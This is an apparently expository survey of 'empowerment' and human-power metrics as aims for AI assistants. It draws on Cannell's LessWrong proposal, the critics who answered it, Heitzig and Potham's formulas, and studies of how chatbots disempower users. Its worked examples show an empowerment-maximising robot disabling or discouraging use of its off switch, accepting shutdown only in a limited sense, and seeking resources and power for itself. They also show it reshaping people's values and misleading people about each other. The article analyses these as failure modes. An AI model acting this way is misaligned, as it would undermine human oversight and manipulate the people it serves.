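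Finally, defenders can say that empowerment was only meant as a heuristic. This is true of Salge and Polani, who consider safety, compliance and robustness secondary to the robot's main mission. They would use empowerment, for example, to choose among actions that achieve the same result. Economists have studied a ranking with this structure. A version by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, which Foster describes, ranks menus by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties. Used as a tie-breaker, empowerment needs no model of goals because the mission already provides one. This defence doesn't cover the stronger claim by Du and colleagues, whose robot on the grid had no other information about what the person wanted.

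Elsewhere in their paper, Ellis and colleagues more modestly classify empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment serves as a proxy for the person's reward. How good a proxy is depends on which rewards people actually have, so this description leaves room for a prior over goals. With this proxy, the person also loses the ability to show the robot what they value. In the assistance game with paperclips and staples, the person could make one of each to show that they valued both about equally. A robot that maximised the person's channel capacity would ignore this signal and keep treating every distinguishable outcome alike.

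## When keeping options open works against the person

An assistant that maximises someone's empowerment can get in their way, even when the sensors are well chosen and goals are spread evenly over all outcomes. People need a range of options so they can reach whatever they turn out to want, but reaching it may mean giving up most of those options.

### Goals that close options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having the child. If they could travel to 16 places before and only 4 afterwards, and only holiday destinations count, their empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2. An assistant with no other information about what they want then has a reason to intervene.

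The option of having a child adds to the couple's empowerment only while they leave it unused. Similarly, the agent in Salge and Polani's cliff example never uses its option to jump. This is sensible at a cliff, but people usually value an option because they might want to use it.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes human empowerment as the main aim of advanced AI. One critic of the post gives examples of people who choose to limit their options, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. The same critic cites the lunar lander copilot that hovered instead of landing.

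Cannell replies that the landing game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would be the more empowering choice. Cannell also argues that many apparent losses are exchanges. The submarine trip costs money, but it gives the tourists a story to tell others, which is a kind of social influence. Both replies are right about some cases. Having a child might also increase the parents' influence in the long run, but that would be a coincidence, since influence is probably not why they wanted one. Cannell accepts some real exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone.

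The critic also considers an assistant that normally maximises empowerment but switches to goal inference when it detects that the person intends to commit to something. This would deal with the family, but to recognise the intention, the assistant would need a model of the person's goals for the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

The most difficult example in the discussion is a person who, after centuries of good life, makes a considered decision to end it. Cannell agrees that an assistant maximising only that person's empowerment would oppose the decision, and counts this in the method's favour because someone whose wish to die came from a brain tumour, for instance, would have wanted protection from it beforehand. That argument covers wishes caused by illness but doesn't settle whether to oppose a considered decision, and another commenter points out that several countries permit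 euthanasia. The formula treats both cases the same because death reduces empowerment to zero in each.

### Limits that pay off later

Some restrictions increase a person's options later. Suppose someone is considering an eight-week evening course. Without it, they can bring about four outcomes in any week, which is 2 bits of empowerment. During the course they can bring about only one (0 bits), and afterwards 16 (4 bits). An assistant with a horizon of less than eight weeks calculates a loss of 2 bits and advises against the course, while one with a longer horizon calculates a gain of 2 bits.

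An assistant that looks further ahead may avoid this problem. Cannell makes this argument about the assistant that blocked a hallway in the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues. That assistant stopped blocking the hallway when its horizon was long enough. But a longer horizon requires far more computation. It also requires predictions about the distant future, whereas Salge and Polani consider it an advantage of empowerment that it needs only a short-term forward model.

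A very long horizon creates the opposite problem, because the assistant never lets the person spend anything. Suppose someone has £1,000 that doubles every year they leave it invested. They have ten years to live, and their enjoyment is proportional to what they spend. If they don't mind waiting, their best plan is to save for nine years and spend £512,000 in the tenth. An assistant that maximises their options also saves for nine years, but in the tenth it still prefers saving, because money in the bank keeps more options open than money spent. The person therefore gets no enjoyment from the money, even though the assistant departs from their best plan in only one year.

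Cannell suggests giving the assistant a discount rate that matches the person's own, so that it accepts some long-term loss for the sake of short-term options. However, the assistant would still value the options and not the enjoyment itself. Cannell also warns that discounting too heavily breaks the link between empowerment and long-term goals that the proposal depends on.

### Options a person can't use

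Cannell points out that you could type a sequence of keystrokes right now that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If we calculate channel capacity over every possible sequence of actions, that money is already within your reach, even though you don't know what to type.

The same problem arises with ordinary devices. Suppose an assistant can give someone a remote control with 4 clearly labelled buttons or one with 64 unlabelled buttons, each for a different channel. The person knows what two of the 64 do but can't tell the rest apart.

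| Remote control | Empowerment if we ignore what the person knows | Empowerment given what the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 labelled buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 64 buttons, of which the person knows 2 | 6 bits | 1.58 bits |

With the larger remote, the person effectively has three choices: either of the two channels they know, or a random one from the rest. An assistant that takes this into account chooses the smaller remote. It also has a reason to teach, because explaining all 64 buttons would raise the person's empowerment from 1.58 bits to 6. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it requires a model of what the person knows and can work out. Cannell likewise proposes counting only actions that a realistic model of the agent could produce.

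Another commenter imagines a more extreme device, a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different future, so the person has enormous influence by the usual formula, but they don't know which action leads where. Taking their knowledge into account answers this part of the objection. But the commenter adds that people may not want certain powers even if they understand them. They may want others to have a say, worry that power would corrupt them, or prefer not to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

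Allowing for mistakes doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a panel has three useful buttons, and the person's finger slips to a random other button once in a hundred presses. The person's empowerment is then 1.49 bits. Adding a fourth button that would cause a disaster raises it to 1.90 bits, because the disaster is one more outcome the person could bring about. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would account for the options that the disaster destroys, but over a single step the assistant has a reason to install the button.

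### Changing the person instead of the world

An assistant may also be able to raise the score by changing the person, or by changing what either of them observes. Which of these changes work depends on exactly what the assistant measures.

| Quantity the assistant maximises | What it could change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity from actions to perceptions | What the person perceives | Surrounding them with mirrors |
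| Capacity in the situations the person will reach | What the person chooses on the way there | Making them care more about money and less about friends |
| Effective empowerment | How predictably the person behaves | Unsettling a firm habit |
| Effective empowerment, estimated from the assistant's own observations | What the assistant observes | Ignoring information that explains the person's choices |

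Cannell gives the example of a person in front of a mirror, who can produce many different images by moving and so has more influence on what they see. He suggests measuring influence on the state of the world instead. The mirror then adds nothing, because how the person is standing already determines the image.

In a comment on Cannell's post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises the problem of an AI changing a person's choices. It would be good for an AI to spend Monday acquiring resources and give them to someone on Tuesday. Brainwashing them on Monday to be hungrier for power would be bad, even though they may also have more resources from Tuesday on. Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would distinguish these cases. The capacity in any one situation doesn't depend on what the person wants, but their wants affect which situations they get into later.

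Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. This makes manipulation less useful but doesn't rule it out where it is easy. The post describes using clever words to steer people towards greater future empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit".

Effective empowerment gives an assistant a more direct reason to change a person's behaviour, because weakening a firm habit can raise the person's score even if their options stay the same.

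The assistant might even raise the score by observing less. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever the forecast says rain, which is half the time. An assistant that reads the forecast can predict the choice and counts it as 0 bits, while one that ignores the forecast can't predict it and counts it as 1 bit, because the choice determines whether the person later has an umbrella. Myers and colleagues mention the problem of a robot restricting its own observations, which could arise in this way.

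The umbrella example also shows a conflict between influencing the world and responding to it. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes David Abel's work on plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Abel proved that no agent can maximise both plasticity and empowerment. If a person follows the forecast, it has 1 bit of influence on their action, and they have no influence over the umbrella beyond what the forecast already explains. If they ignore the forecast and toss a coin, the two amounts are swapped, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would favour the coin toss.

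A designer could remove the assistant's incentive to change people's behaviour by calculating its score from how they behaved before they met it. But then teaching them new skills wouldn't raise the score. To keep the incentive to teach, the designer would have to specify which changes to a person count as improvements.

### The assistant's own power

An assistant can't help anyone if it is broken or switched off. Suppose a person can bring about four outcomes with a robot's help and only two without it. Giving the robot an off switch adds a fifth outcome and raises the person's empowerment from 2 to 2.32 bits. Pressing the switch lowers it to 1 bit, because the person is left with the two outcomes they can bring about alone.

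The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, but also a reason to talk the person out of using it. If it thinks they are more than about 24% likely to press the switch, it does better to disable it and keep their empowerment at 2 bits. A robot that infers goals could treat the attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong, as Jeon and colleagues pointed out, but one that maximises channel capacity would not use that evidence.

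A robot that plans over a long horizon also has reason to gather resources before helping. Suppose it can open one door a day, or spend a day fetching a tool that lets it open three a day. If it plans only one day ahead, it opens a door, but if it plans three days ahead, it fetches the tool first, because this gives the person six open doors instead of three. Fetching a tool is harmless, but over years the same reasoning favours acquiring money and computing power before doing much for the person.

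Cannell accepts that an AI that wants to empower people would at first seek power for itself, so its plans would look much like those of an AI that cares only about itself. He calls this "probably bad news", because people could not tell the two apart by what they do or say. Cannell recommends testing AI systems in simulated worlds where the difference would show up earlier, and examining their internal workings.

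Cannell defends the proposal by arguing that an AI maximising people's empowerment would also give them power over itself. It might eventually conclude that the best way to empower them was to hand over all its computing resources, and that it had no further reason to exist. In the off-switch example, however, the robot gives the person power over it only as long as it doesn't expect them to use that power.

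The commenter JenniferRM, who raised the case of the considered death, makes the same point. If people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, they still need it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Cannell argued that corrigibility is useful only if an AI starts with the wrong aim. But nobody can be certain in advance that the aim is right, and the objections above give specific reasons to doubt it.

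### The dispute over empowerment as an aim for AI

Cannell's proposal is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Cannell argues in the post that a safe AI does not need an accurate model of human values and "simply needs to empower us." The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals need many of the same means, such as knowledge, wealth and staying alive.

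In the discussion, Cannell puts the claim into a formula. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ how much a person values that state and $P$ how much power they have in it. With $f$ for the process that turns an aim into a plan and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the claim is that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} f\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

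As the future gets more weight, the best plan for increasing someone's power gets closer to the best plan for satisfying their values. Cannell expects this to hold for a wide class of values, but not for someone who wants to die.

The formula works well in years when a person should save, but less well in the year when they should spend. Taking $\gamma$ towards 1 does not help. If the person with the £1,000 lived for ever and didn't mind waiting, saving for one more year would always be better. Plans for power and plans for enjoyment would then agree, but only because both would put off spending for ever, so the person would never enjoy the money.

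Cannell also argues from uncertainty. Human values change over time, and errors in predicting them accumulate, so an AI that handled this properly would end up with a very wide spread of possible values for the distant future. Cannell argues that maximising empowerment is equivalent to planning for that spread. This again assumes an even prior over goals, which is easier to defend for people's values in a thousand years than for whether someone with a prescription wants to go to the pharmacy. Even in a thousand years, though, some futures would surely be more desirable than others.

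Byrnes separates three questions: whether an AI would have a robust concept of empowerment, whether training could make it pursue that concept, and whether the result would be good. On the first question, Byrnes asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and finds no clear answer. Cannell replies that the AI would not have to learn the concept from examples, because designers would build in a measure of empowerment as its basic aim.

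Byrnes worries that training an AI to dislike human helplessness could have side effects. A person distressed by someone's helplessness can help them, but can also avoid thinking about them or stop regarding them as someone who matters. An AI might learn any of these responses.

The main disagreement is over whether the result would be good. Charlie Steiner compares changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, while others join rivers that flow to the sea. The sea is the problem, because it stands for an end point that many different values reach. An AI designed only to make people powerful has a reason to turn them into beings who want power for its own sake. It would do the same to a kind person, a sadist or a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and the differences between them would disappear.

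Cannell answers that the AI would have to preserve people's identities, since otherwise it would no longer be empowering the same people. Steiner replies that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything else, so the future person would only have to pass whatever test of identity the AI used. Steiner also doubts that friendship or beauty would survive just because they are somewhat empowering, since an AI searching for the most empowering arrangement would probably find something more effective.

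Cannell concedes much of this, writing in the post that maximising empowerment alone may eventually strip away some human values, though not most of them, and that an AI serving a narrow group might try to end reproduction. In the comments, Cannell limits the claim to people's long-term wants and proposes learning their short-term wants from them, which is why the title says "almost". Cannell later told Byrnes that an AI could aim to maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, so that its objective would not depend on how they used it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the AI's reason to oppose people spending their power.

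A fixed date seems better than a horizon that keeps moving forward, but the AI could still change people before that date, and they would have to wait until then for anything that would reduce their options. Adding a learned model of short-term wants makes the proposal a mixture of empowerment and goal inference. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that an AI only needs to empower us.

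### Do people want influence?

If people generally seek influence, an assistant that provides it is more likely to give them something they want. The largest study to look for this motive, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover up to 720 others, with no reward apart from the discoveries.

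Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to create. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. They estimated which combinations would look promising to players, and compared each move with a random alternative. Expected empowerment predicted players' choices better (regression weight 0.38) than a preference for rarely used elements did (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after finding empowering elements, but not after combinations that merely succeeded.

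Part of this effect may come from players choosing combinations they simply expect to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared only pairs of moves that both succeeded or both failed, using the game's true rules, the weight of empowerment was 0.08. In a follow-up with about 100 people per version, the effect was present in a simplified game but disappeared when scrambled pictures and meaningless names replaced the elements. So people seem to seek empowerment only where they can guess what leads to what. Participants in the follow-up earned money for new elements, so the follow-up is weaker evidence about intrinsic motivation.

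The game also leaves out the conflict that matters most for an assistant, when choosing one option means losing another. Players keep every element they create and can reuse it without limit. The study is good evidence that people like to gain options when they give up nothing in return, but it can't show how much they would give up to keep them.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them goals. Participants who achieved more in the game also had higher empowerment, while a measure of information gain showed no such relationship. But this is only a correlation, and it arises partly because the empowerment score counted only effects that a player had experienced, so players who discovered more things to do tended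 to score higher on both achievement and empowerment.

Lidayan and colleagues also found that, among the ten children who talked enough for the analysis, those who more often stated a goal aloud, such as needing to find meat, achieved more (correlation 0.8). The sample is tiny and they call the finding preliminary, but it suggests that people who explore freely may do so by setting themselves goals rather than by trying to keep as many options open as possible.

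The evidence is clearer that having very little influence is unpleasant. The 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith linked low empowerment to frustration in a control task, and Salge and Polani also cite Martin Seligman's 1975 argument that people suffer psychologically when their actions have random effects or none. It doesn't follow that people want as much influence as possible.

People sometimes welcome having little influence. In *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) collected players' accounts of feeling empowered or disempowered in video games. Disempowering experiences were often negative, but players appreciated some of them for what they added to the story. Heroic victories tended to follow long periods of failure. An assistant that kept the player's options open might well have prevented those failures.

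### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Language models have made it possible to study on a large scale how assistants affect people's control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

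The risks are to a person's judgement and values. An assistant can distort their picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It can make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that should express their values, such as writing messages to their partner. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next.

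| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that such distortion really happened | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | below 1% |

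Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. Some did return, and said things like "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with long-term empowerment, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The assistant most often distorted reality by flattering users and agreeing with them, and someone can enjoy agreement without wanting to hand over their decisions.

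None of this measures empowerment in the sense of channel capacity. Sharma and colleagues write that their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities". On their definition, a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is empowered, even though a cell leaves very few options. Someone who could have written anything they liked to a partner, but sent 50 messages written by a chatbot, may be disempowered. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to treat those messages as a problem.

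Effective empowerment would detect a user who always sends the assistant's draft word for word. The draft already shows what they will do, so their action scores 0 bits. But it could miss a user who acts on a conspiracy theory that the assistant has confirmed, because their action can still score high if the assistant can't predict what they will do about the theory.

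## Power as the ability to attain whatever one might want

Empowerment measures how much difference a person can make, not how well they can get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead propose measuring how many goals the person could attain. Their robot goes through a list of goals a person might have and works out how likely the person would be to attain each one if they wanted it, without estimating which goal they actually have.

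Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. It also assumes that a person makes the best possible use of their actions, although people make mistakes. And it covers only one person, so it gives no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

### One person's power

A goal here is a condition of the world, represented by the set $g$ of all states in which it holds. "The door is open" is the set of states with an open door. The person's capability to attain $g$ from state $s$ is

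$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$, assuming that the person acts like someone who wants $g$ and the robot follows its own policy. Because of the discount factor $\gamma_h$, a goal counts for less the longer it takes, so capability is a discounted probability of success. The person's individual power combines the capabilities for all goals in the list $\mathcal{G}$:

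$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$, which is greater than 1, sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. If a person can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, but no other goals, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits.

Heitzig and Potham proved that this is the only formula, up to the choice of unit and of $\zeta$, that meets a list of requirements:

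- Power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to, and it rises when any of them rises.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.
- Power rises if capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.
- Delaying every goal equally does not change the ranking.
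- If a person's life splits into two unrelated parts, their powers in the two parts add up.

Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta=2$. With this value, a person who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and one who faces the same outcomes at random has $-\log_2 k$. The formula for capability has a weaker basis, because the requirements don't determine it uniquely and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula that meets them.

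### Two drinks machines

Suppose a person might want tea, coffee or soup, and a robot can install one of two machines. The first always works but offers only tea and coffee. The second offers all three drinks but dispenses nothing one time in three. We ignore discounting and set $\zeta=2$.

| | Tea and coffee, always works | All three, fails 1 time in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for tea, coffee, soup | 1, 1, 0 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
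| Channel capacity | 1 bit | $\tfrac23\log_2 3\approx1.06$ bits |
| Individual power | $\log_2 2=1$ bit | $\log_2\tfrac43\approx0.42$ bits |

A robot that maximises channel capacity installs the second machine, while one that maximises individual power installs the first. Neither choice is clearly better, because someone who is equally likely to want each drink gets what they want two times in three from either machine. With $\zeta=1$ the new measure would rank the machines equally, so it ranks the first higher here only because of the reliability requirement.

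Suppose someone repairs the second machine, but its buttons look so alike that people press the right one only two times in three. The capacity from buttons to drinks rises to 1.58 bits, but individual power stays at 0.42 bits because it depends on which button a person who wanted tea would actually press.

To calculate this, the robot needs a probability for every action the person might take, given each state and each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham mostly take this model as given. One version they suggest mixes habits with noisily rational choice and includes what the person expects other people to do, so it can reflect social norms.

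### Adding up over people and time

The robot combines the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into a single number,

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $\xi>0$ sets how averse the robot is to inequality. The people with the least power dominate the sum, and someone with unlimited power drops out of it. If $\xi=1$ and two people have 1 bit each, $P=0$. If one of them loses that last bit, $P$ falls below zero, no matter how much power the other gains.

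This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham proved that it holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi}-1$ other people, which is only one person when $\xi=1$. Among 1,001 people with 1 bit each, taking one person's last bit would improve the formula's score if each of the others gained 0.0015 bits.

Long-term power then covers the whole future from time $t$:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

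The expectation is over possible futures, and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. The parameter $\eta$ makes the robot averse to power that varies over time, and $\rho$ makes it averse to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion in both cases, although the requirements would also allow a robot that is indifferent to variation and uncertainty or even seeks them.

Aversion to variation makes the robot less willing to accept temporary sacrifices. For example, the eight-week evening course reduces the number of outcomes a person can attain each week from four to one, then raises it to 16. If each outcome counts as a goal and we simply add up the bits, the gain makes up for the loss 16 weeks after the course starts. With the formula for $L$, no discounting and the other parameters set to 1, this takes 40 weeks.

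### Soft maximisation

The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses at random, with probabilities

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term power that the robot expects after action $a$. This is the same rule as in the model of a noisily rational person. With $\beta_r=5$, an action that scores 1 bit higher than the only alternative is 32 times as likely, so the robot takes it 97% of the time.

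The agent maximises human power only softly because the measure of power may be wrong. In the announcement of a talk on *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig wrote that a strict maximiser would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, which a strict maximiser could drive to extremes.

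Soft maximisation limits this risk only slightly if the error is systematic. With $\beta_r=5$, an action that the robot overrates by 1 bit still becomes 32 times as likely relative to the others. Randomness also makes the robot take an action that is 2 bits worse than the alternative about once in a thousand decisions, which is too often if the action is irreversible.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the earlier version of the proposal, illustrates this problem with the example of a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which could destroy the world. A robot that allows for its own random errors will eventually stop opening boxes. A smaller $\beta_r$ makes it stop earlier, but also makes it more likely to open another box by mistake. The paper suggests that the robot could plan as if it were error-prone and then act more carefully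 than it had assumed.

### What the robot would do

The evidence for the resulting behaviour is mostly mathematical, and its strength varies.

| Behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Proof for one noisily rational person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation | Proof for a robot that cares only about present power |
| Commits itself to predictable reactions | Proof for a perfectly rational person and a strictly maximising robot |
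| Allows pausing but usually not destruction | Calculation in a small model |
| Fetches a key and opens a door | Simulation on one map |
| Follows norms, divides resources equally, withholds dangerous tools | Conjecture, with small worked examples |
| Gains power for itself, misleads people about each other | Conjecture, with small worked examples |

For a person with rationality $\beta_h$, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. If $\beta_h=2$ and $\zeta=2$, this is about six. A seventh option would add a goal but also make mistakes more likely.

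Suppose a robot can ask a person to confirm a command, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and $\gamma_h=0.99$. If the robot obeys at once, the capability for each of two possible commands is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, but asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake, so the robot asks once. This example assumes that the robot commits in advance to obeying after a fixed number of confirmations. The proof shows how many it would choose, but not that a far-sighted robot without such a commitment would eventually obey.

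Suppose a robot can perform task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot commits to a different task for each button and labels them, and the person presses the right one 90% of the time, their power is $\log_2(2\times0.9^2)\approx0.70$ bits. If the robot performs task A regardless, their power is 0 bits. If the buttons are unlabelled, the person has to guess, and their power is −1 bit. A robot that maximises the person's power therefore labels the buttons and follows the instruction, without estimating which task the person wants.

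The 2025 paper gets this result by assuming that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. The paper justifies this assumption by the incentive it creates for the robot, not because it is realistic. The 2026 proof instead makes the milder assumption that people think anything the robot hasn't ruled out is possible.

The example with the buttons also shows a problem with the preference for reliability. If the person would press the right button only 70% of the time, labelling the buttons gives them −0.03 bits, so the robot would perform task A without asking. If the person is equally likely to want either task, they would then get what they want half the time instead of 70% of the time.

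**Shutdown.** Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. They conclude that it will usually leave only the pause button working, because destruction would end its help permanently. Their calculation gives the person's power in bits but then treats these figures as numbers of goals. If we redo it in bits, with $\xi\eta=1$, the robot prefers a working pause button to none as long as

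$$\gamma_r\,p\,(R-1)<1,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person pauses it at any step and $R$ is the factor by which its help multiplies the effective number of goals they can attain.

A robot that doubles that number always accepts the pause button, while one that multiplies it by 11 accepts it only if $p$ is below about 10%. The condition for the destroy button is much stricter. If $R=2$, $\gamma_r=0.99$ and $p=1\%$, the robot enables it only if the chance that the person will press it is below about 0.17% at each step. The general conclusion still holds after the correction, but the robot accepts shutdown only in a limited sense, since a more useful robot is less willing to let people switch it off.

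The simulation in the 2025 paper placed a person behind a locked door on a small grid, with every open cell as a possible goal. The robot first learned a model of how the person would head for each cell, then learned its own policy with $\zeta=2$, $\xi=1$ and $\beta_r=5$. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions, but not that it has an advantage over channel capacity, because a robot that maximised the person's empowerment over a long enough horizon would also have reason to open the door.

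**Less welcome behaviour.** In another example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to cooperate.

| | Chance that each person attains their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ¾ and ¾ |
| Only one cooperates | ⅓ for the cooperator, 1 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | ⅙ and ⅙ |

Each of two people does better by cooperating if they expect the other to refuse. A robot that can influence their beliefs therefore convinces each that the other will refuse, and both cooperate. This scores higher than either outcome in which both hold correct beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and how they really behave.

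The robot can also gain power as a side effect. If it finds switches that only it can understand, it keeps them, because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help anyone. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power grows too.

### Which objections it answers

The new measure largely excludes influence that a person can't use or has no use for. Useless switches add nothing if no goal on the list involves them, and buttons that people can't tell apart add little. It also detects the rewired interface that gives people the opposite of what they ask for, because every capability falls to zero.

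Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved more generally that high individual power guarantees that people's behaviour will reveal a certain amount of information about their goals, and that this amount can't exceed their empowerment. With two goals and a 90% chance of attaining whichever one the person has, the guaranteed amount is 0.53 bits. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high individual power, as the board of useless switches shows.

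Goals that close off other options are harder to handle. A robot that always prevented a couple from having a child would have to count that goal as unattainable, which lowers their power now. But once they try to have one, the robot can still keep more of their other goals within reach by delaying them. A robot that gives weight to the future also opposes a considered decision to die. The 2025 paper calculates when a robot would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has about 100 attainable goals and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the robot would give them the pill only if the chance that they would take it were below one in a million at each step.

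### What it has to assume

The list of possible goals now affects the measure much as the choice of sensors did before. Each goal has equal weight, so the measure again assumes a uniform prior over goals, this time explicitly. As with the counters in the pharmacy, splitting one goal into several gives it more influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the measure could game the choice of list.

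Heitzig and Potham recognise that a separate list of goals is open to distortion and manipulation, and consider making every state a possible goal, with each history leading to its own state. That would bring back the problem with the useless switches. The board with seven switches allows 585 different histories of up to three steps, while connecting the person to four real goals allows at most 28. If each history is a goal and we ignore discounting, the board scores 9.2 bits and the connection at most 4.8. Avoiding this requires a judgement about which differences matter to people.

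The model of human behaviour is another possible source of error. The robot needs it to predict what a person with each possible goal would do. Goal inference requires the same predictions, though the robot doesn't infer anyone's goal from them. If the model overestimates people's abilities, the robot will overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking".

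The formulas for $P$ and $L$ also depend on who and what they include. When $\xi=1$, one person with 3 bits of power gives $P=3$, but two such people give $P=2$. Adding anyone with finite power lowers the score, so a robot that could influence population size would have a reason to keep it small. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise.

Time creates a similar problem, because each extra moment adds a positive term to the sum inside $L$, which lowers the score. If $P=2$ throughout, with no discounting and $\eta=\rho=1$, a future of one step scores 2 bits and a future of three steps scores 0.42 bits. As written, the formula can favour a future that ends sooner. A designer could avoid this by comparing only futures of equal length and continuing to count the state in which a future ends.

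### Less ambitious uses

Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise between their proposal and an assistance game. The robot would start with equal weights on all goals and adjust them as it learned what people want. This would reduce the dependence on equal weights, but bring back the risks of inferring goals. Another option is to use the measure as a constraint. The robot would infer and pursue the goals of the person it serves, but only through actions it expects not to reduce people's long-term power.

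The measure could also help to monitor AI systems that pursue other aims. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much people's goals shape what happens from how often users attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a typical interaction satisfies. With four possible goals, an 80% success rate and one goal satisfied per interaction on average, the bound is 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. Calculating it requires someone to label the goals and successes in the records first. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the bound as a reward, because this would corrupt the measurement. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also supports trying formal measures of power for monitoring, but cautions that they may not be suitable targets for an AI to optimise.

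## Bystanders and groups

An assistant usually works among people it doesn't serve. These bystanders can lose influence when the assistant's user gains it, even though nobody means them harm. This differs from a game in which an opponent deliberately minimises a player's empowerment.

A landing light has two switches, one for the user and one for a bystander, and an assistant can wire it in three ways. The table gives the mutual information between each person's switch and the light, assuming that the two people set their switches independently and that each uses both positions equally often.

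| Wiring | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The light follows the user's switch | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The light is on only if both switches are on | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
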